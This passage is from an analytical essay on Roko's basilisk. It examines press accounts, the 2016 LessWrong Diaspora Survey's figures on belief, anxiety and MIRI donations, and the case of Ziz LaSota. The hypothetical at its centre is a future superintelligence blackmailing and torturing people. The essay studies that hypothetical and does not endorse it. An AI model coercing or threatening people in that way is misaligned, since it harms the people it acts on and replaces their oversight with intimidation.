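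Chivers had called the basilisk an argument, and nobody in the quoted lines accepts it. In the next sentence, Brown called it a belief. He then mentioned that the idea came from Yudkowsky's website and that Yudkowsky had banned discussion of it. Both statements are true, but neither shows that anyone believed it.

Brown then qualified this, acknowledging that the basilisk has many versions and that some people who fear AI "will say they don't believe in any version of it". Even so, he thought the story showed what powers rationalists think a superintelligence would have, and he followed this with Slate's claim about nightmares and breakdowns. His point about powers is better than his point about belief, because the objection that LessWrong's wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, attributes to commenters concerns the AI's motives. People can make that objection and still accept that an AI might be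 able to copy a human mind. But rationalists say openly that they expect a superintelligence to be extremely powerful, so Brown did not need the basilisk to prove it.

He also argued that the story does harm whether or not anyone believes it, because outsiders come away with the impression of an impossibly powerful AI even if someone tells them not to take the torture seriously. His argument is plausible, though it would also apply to his own retelling.

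The blogger at West Coast Stat Views, who quoted all of this, ignored Brown's qualification and called the rationalists "True Believers" whom the basilisk had "terrorized". The blogger declined to examine the idea that an AI would go to so much trouble over something that could not change the past, apparently unaware that LessWrong's commenters had raised much the same objection in 2010. The blogger then asked why anyone should mind if a character in a simulation happened to have their name. Chivers had already answered this in brackets, by saying that the copy shares your whole mind and not just your name. Many philosophers would reject that answer, but the blogger did not address it.

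Chivers's way of explaining the basilisk made this easier. He wrote in the AI's voice and addressed the reader as "you", which makes the threat vivid and the lines attractive to quote. The lines include no warning about what readers should not conclude from them, though he later recommended that researchers give such warnings.

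## What surveys and individual cases show about belief and fear

Three years before Chivers's book came out, rationalists answered a survey on whether they believed Roko's argument and whether it had ever worried them. Gwern had called for a basilisk question in 2013, and in a discussion of the Slate article another LessWrong user had asked what fraction of the forum's posters thought the risk was real.

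*2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (Ingres, 2016) reports that the survey ran online from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and drew 3,083 respondents. Ingres, the pseudonymous member who ran it, aimed it at the "diaspora" because many people had left LessWrong for other blogs. Of those who answered the question, 13% still read LessWrong regularly, while 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex. The respondents' median age was 26, and more than four in five were men.

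People chose whether to take the survey, so respondents are not a random sample of the rationalists of 2016, let alone of the people who used LessWrong in 2010. Anyone the basilisk had frightened away for good probably never saw the survey. Its reach beyond LessWrong helps a little, since someone could have left the forum and still read Scott Alexander.

Ingres gave the basilisk a whole section, reasoning that one or two questions would leave people free to speculate about the rest. Of the 2,077 people who answered the first question, 1,521 (73%) knew what the basilisk was and another 158 had only heard of it. When asked where they had read the argument, 323 people named Roko's post and 314 named RationalWiki. Many of the 323 must have read a copy, because the original was up for less than four hours. Only 71 named a news article, so the press had little to do with how most of these people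 learned of the idea.

### How many believed the argument

In the survey, 1,469 people answered a question about whether Roko's argument was correct. Of these, 75 (5.1%) said yes and 1,055 (71.8%) said no. The other 339 (23.1%) said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons.

Respondents who gave that middle answer might, for example, have thought the reasoning valid but one of the premises false, or have accepted the whole argument and intended to refuse the blackmail. None of them believed that they were under threat. But together with the 75 they make up 28% of those who answered, which gives some support to the member who told Bensinger in 2015 that many people had found something like Roko's argument plausible.

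A plain yes did not always mean that the person feared the AI. On another question, about 36 of the 75 said that thought experiments of this kind are dangerous for reasons of decision theory. These people, roughly 2.5% of the sample, come closest to the belief that Slate attributed to "at least some" members. The other half's answers are puzzling, since an argument that puts its readers at risk can hardly be both correct and harmless. Ingres wondered whether some of them thought the basilisk was a good thing, and later heard second-hand that Roko himself thought so, because people could trade with a future superintelligence for rewards as well as to avoid punishment.

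Belief in some danger was more common than belief in Roko's version of it. In all, 199 people (13%) thought basilisk-like thought experiments were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, alone or combined with social reasons. Most of them had not called Roko's argument correct. Yudkowsky described his own position similarly in 2014, saying that Roko was wrong but that some variant might not be. A larger group, 253 people, thought the danger was that such ideas make everybody involved look foolish. Just over half of those who answered saw no danger.

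The 5.1% surprised Ingres, who had expected a couple of percentage points at most. Surveys usually attract a few people who will say yes to anything, and Ingres regretted not adding a control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the 75 were serious. Eight of them had earlier said they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was. Excluding them leaves 67.

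The survey included an invented story, "Synthesis", to catch people who claim to have read everything. Seven respondents said they had read all of it, and only one of them also said that the basilisk was correct, so careless or boastful answers explain very little of the figure. Trolls are harder to count, because a hostile respondent who wanted to make rationalists look credulous would have had no reason to claim to have read the story. Ingres found no sign of an organised effort but had not looked thoroughly.

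The true figure could also be higher, because believers had a reason to keep quiet. Ingres found eight people who skipped the first basilisk question but answered the depression question right after that section, so few seem to have avoided the subject openly. Others could have falsely claimed never to have heard of it. Ingres doubted that many had, after meeting quite a few rationalists and feeling fairly sure that none of them would call the argument correct. This is weak evidence, since Ingres also thought they would all be offended by the question.

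### How many were afraid, and for how long

Fear was more common than belief. Of 1,606 people, 142 (8.8%) said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 189 (11.8%) said they had, but only because they worry about everything. Together they make up 20.6%, though the question counted even a second of anxiety. Far fewer were worried at the time of the survey: 29 people (1.8%) said they were, and 60 (3.7%) said they were but worry about everything. Ingres suspected that the questions had unsettled some of these people, since the section used the words "basilisk" and "worry" so often.

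Respondents also gave the longest time they had ever spent worrying about it.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share of all 1,518 who answered | Share of the 804 who had worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never worried | 714 | 47.0% | – |
| A few seconds | 237 | 15.6% | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 19.6% | 37.1% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
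| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Ingres wrote that 93.8% of the people who had worried did so for an hour or less, but that figure mistakenly includes the 714 who had never worried. Of the 804 who had, 711 (88%) stopped within an hour. The other 93 worried for a day or more, which is about twice the share of worriers that Ingres's figure implies. Ingres was still right that the worry usually passed quickly.

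The answers are not entirely consistent. Only 331 people said they had ever felt anxiety, but 804 said how long they had worried, so at least 473 people reported worry but not anxiety. Many of them may have counted the minute they spent working out whether the argument was sound. If so, 804 is too high a count of the people the basilisk upset, and the 93 who worried for at least a day are a better guide to how many it seriously bothered. Thirteen of the 93 reported a month or more, including four who chose "years".

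These people were a small minority, but they far outnumbered the one person whose nightmares Roko had mentioned. The survey had no questions about nightmares or breakdowns, so it cannot confirm Slate's claim about them. It also cannot show what happened in the days after the post appeared, because most respondents probably came across the idea later, often together with the rebuttals.

### Autism, OCD and money

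Ingres used the data to examine Slate's suggestion that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about it, but the link was much stronger for people with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Respondents with schizophrenia seemed less likely to have been anxious, although Ingres warned that there may have been too few of them to tell. Strictly, these results don't test Slate's suggestion, which was about belief in the basilisk, not anxiety about it.

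The result for OCD fits what RationalWiki's editors had seen. The editor who started the site's basilisk article recalled that the people who emailed for help were obsessing over the idea "even though they knew intellectually it was a silly idea". A LessWrong user who read this described a milder reaction to the account of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The user had always thought hell extremely improbable, but after reading the passage felt as if it had become more likely, which was strange because the book was fiction. Such people would have answered no to the survey's question about belief and yes to the one about anxiety. A critic who infers from their distress that they believe the idea will be wrong, and so will a defender who infers from their disbelief that they are not distressed.

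The survey also included a question about donations to MIRI, because RationalWiki and others had claimed that people used the basilisk to raise money. Respondents who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated, and the same was true of those who had merely worried about it. Those who chose the middle answer, that the argument was correct but not applicable, donated about as often as those who rejected it.

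Ingres thought that people who are able to worry about the basilisk probably already worry about AI in general and donate for that reason. A critic could argue instead that fear of the basilisk prompted the donations, and Ingres admitted that the survey could not separate the two explanations. The amounts do not suggest terror, though. The believers gave $6,601 between them, about 5% of the total, which was roughly in proportion to their numbers. Among people who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was ten dollars, whereas Roko's AI would have demanded their entire disposable income.

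Ingres warned that a single troll with a plausible lie could distort the figures. Ingres also openly sided with MIRI, writing that it "gets picked on enough" and inviting its accusers to "put up or shut up" with hard evidence. But in the same analysis, Ingres described the link between worry and donations as probably the survey's strongest evidence that MIRI profits from the basilisk, which someone determined to protect the institute would be unlikely to point out.

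### What observers made of the reaction

Gwern had reached a similar view without any figures, writing that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". Gwern knew the forum well, but the ban kept members from showing what they thought, so "seem" is an important qualification. Gwern also found it funny that critics were so sure who was affected when they knew no such people and were "talking to counterexamples". This remark counts against the critics' stereotype of a frightened member, though Gwern still assumed that some members were affected.

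The anthropologist Beth Singler studied reactions to the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, a term for commitments that take a religious form among people who may not call themselves religious. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she argues that the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, and that treating the coming superintelligence as a being with its own intentions is religious in this sense. She is interested in the tension between this and the open atheism of the rationalists, who want to perfect human reasoning and look down on religion.

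Singler writes that the post caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. Her references include Yudkowsky's comments, the LessWrong and RationalWiki pages, the Slate article and Reddit threads in which people tried to refute the basilisk, but not the 2016 survey. Sources like these are good evidence of how people talked about the idea but poor evidence of how many feared it, because people who dismissed it had little reason to write anything.

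The basilisk can also resemble a religious idea without having believers, and rationalists could see the resemblance themselves. In a written comment collected with the 2016 survey, one respondent described the basilisk as a "Rational Devil" to match the superintelligent AI's "Rational Messiah", and called it "silly and mildly off-putting".

### Ziz LaSota

The best-documented case of lasting fear is that of Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had moved to the Bay Area to work on AI risk. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that she had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk and quoted her blog, where she described coming to believe that all the unfriendly AIs would join forces to torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. By then she was notorious as the alleged leader of the Zizians. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*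 (Fenton, 2026) describes the group as cultlike and linked to six deaths, and reports that LaSota will represent herself against federal gun charges.

LaSota was as well equipped as anyone to understand Roko's argument and had not just picked up a garbled version of it. In her blog post *Net Negative*, she recalls that she began donating to MIRI in 2012, attended CFAR workshops and had read Yudkowsky's paper on CEV.

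But the fear LaSota described differs from Roko's argument on almost every point. Roko's AI is benevolent and punishes people who do too little to save the world, while LaSota expected hostile AIs to punish her for doing too much. Roko's victims could escape by donating more money, but she could have escaped only by abandoning her efforts. In both cases, AIs that do not yet exist will torture people for what they do now.

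Her fear is closer to the blackmail by "distant superintelligences" that alarmed Yudkowsky in 2010. It also matches his example of an AI whose demands are the opposite of those made by Roko's. In theory the two threats cancel out, but that may not comfort a frightened person, who could end up fearing both.

In *The Zizians*, a pseudonymous warning against LaSota's group, Mojave quotes her as writing that she spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks". The plural suggests she feared more than one. Mojave thinks she overcame the anxiety by trying to become a basilisk herself, and says she favoured trials after the singularity for people who had eaten meat. A pamphlet her group brought to a protest at a CFAR reunion in 2019 promised that "good" would destroy hell and punish everyone who would build it. If Mojave is right, LaSota went from fearing future punishment to hoping others would suffer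 it.

That interpretation comes from an opponent. LaSota's former housemate Gwen Danielson complains that most of the press has repeated a hostile website about the group as if it were fact. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz's character*, Danielson remembers LaSota as kind and careful, and does not believe she caused the killings. Danielson took part in the same protest, so is hardly neutral either, and had no contact with LaSota after March 2022. LaSota's own words about torture and basilisks do not depend on whether the opponent or Danielson is right about her character.

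Mojave also reports that the Zizians think surrender is never justified, because anyone who gives in to coercion has chosen to be the kind of person others can coerce. Yudkowsky had recommended much the same policy against acausal blackmail, so LaSota's own decision theory gave her a reason not to be afraid. She may have realized this only later, or it may not have helped.

*Net Negative* describes a different fear that came from the community's ordinary teaching. At a CFAR workshop on AI safety strategy in 2016, the lecturers mentioned that most people who entered the field would probably do more harm than good. LaSota asked someone whose judgement she trusted whether she would too, and the person said yes. She slept for most of the day, then offered to leave the community for ever if at least two thirds of a small group of judges agreed. She also considered suicide, but thought she might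 be "timelessly obligated" to rule it out so that pity would not sway the judges.

LaSota wrote this from memory and warned that the details might be slightly wrong. She also said she did not really believe timeless decision theory applied between humans. Still, the passage shows her using the theory to think about whether to stay alive, which is much more than finding an argument clever. In this episode she was afraid that she would help to destroy the world by mistake, and no AI was threatening her.

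Anna Salamon, the head of CFAR, told the *New York Times* that people thought about AI in an "all-or-nothing" way, expecting it either to bring utopia or to kill everybody. She considered this "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her comment carries weight because she was criticising ideas her own organisation had helped to spread. It also suggests that someone like LaSota could have become desperate without hearing of Roko.

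Other explanations of what happened to the group do not rely on the basilisk either. The Nation (2025) describes the Zizians as "tech nerds" radicalised by message boards and internet forums. Danielson attributes the change in LaSota to how police and rationalists treated the protesters, her despair at factory farming and the influence of a more extreme associate. Whether or not these accounts are right, LaSota's sentence about torture is evidence of what she feared, not of why anybody died.

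Her case refutes the claim that no serious rationalist was ever frightened by anything like the basilisk. It cannot show how common such fear was, because reporters took an interest in her beliefs only after the deaths. The survey had already found 13 people who said they had worried for a month or more, so a reporter looking for a severe case should have expected to find one. It would take several more cases, from people who had not become known through a criminal investigation, to suggest that the survey had missed a large group.
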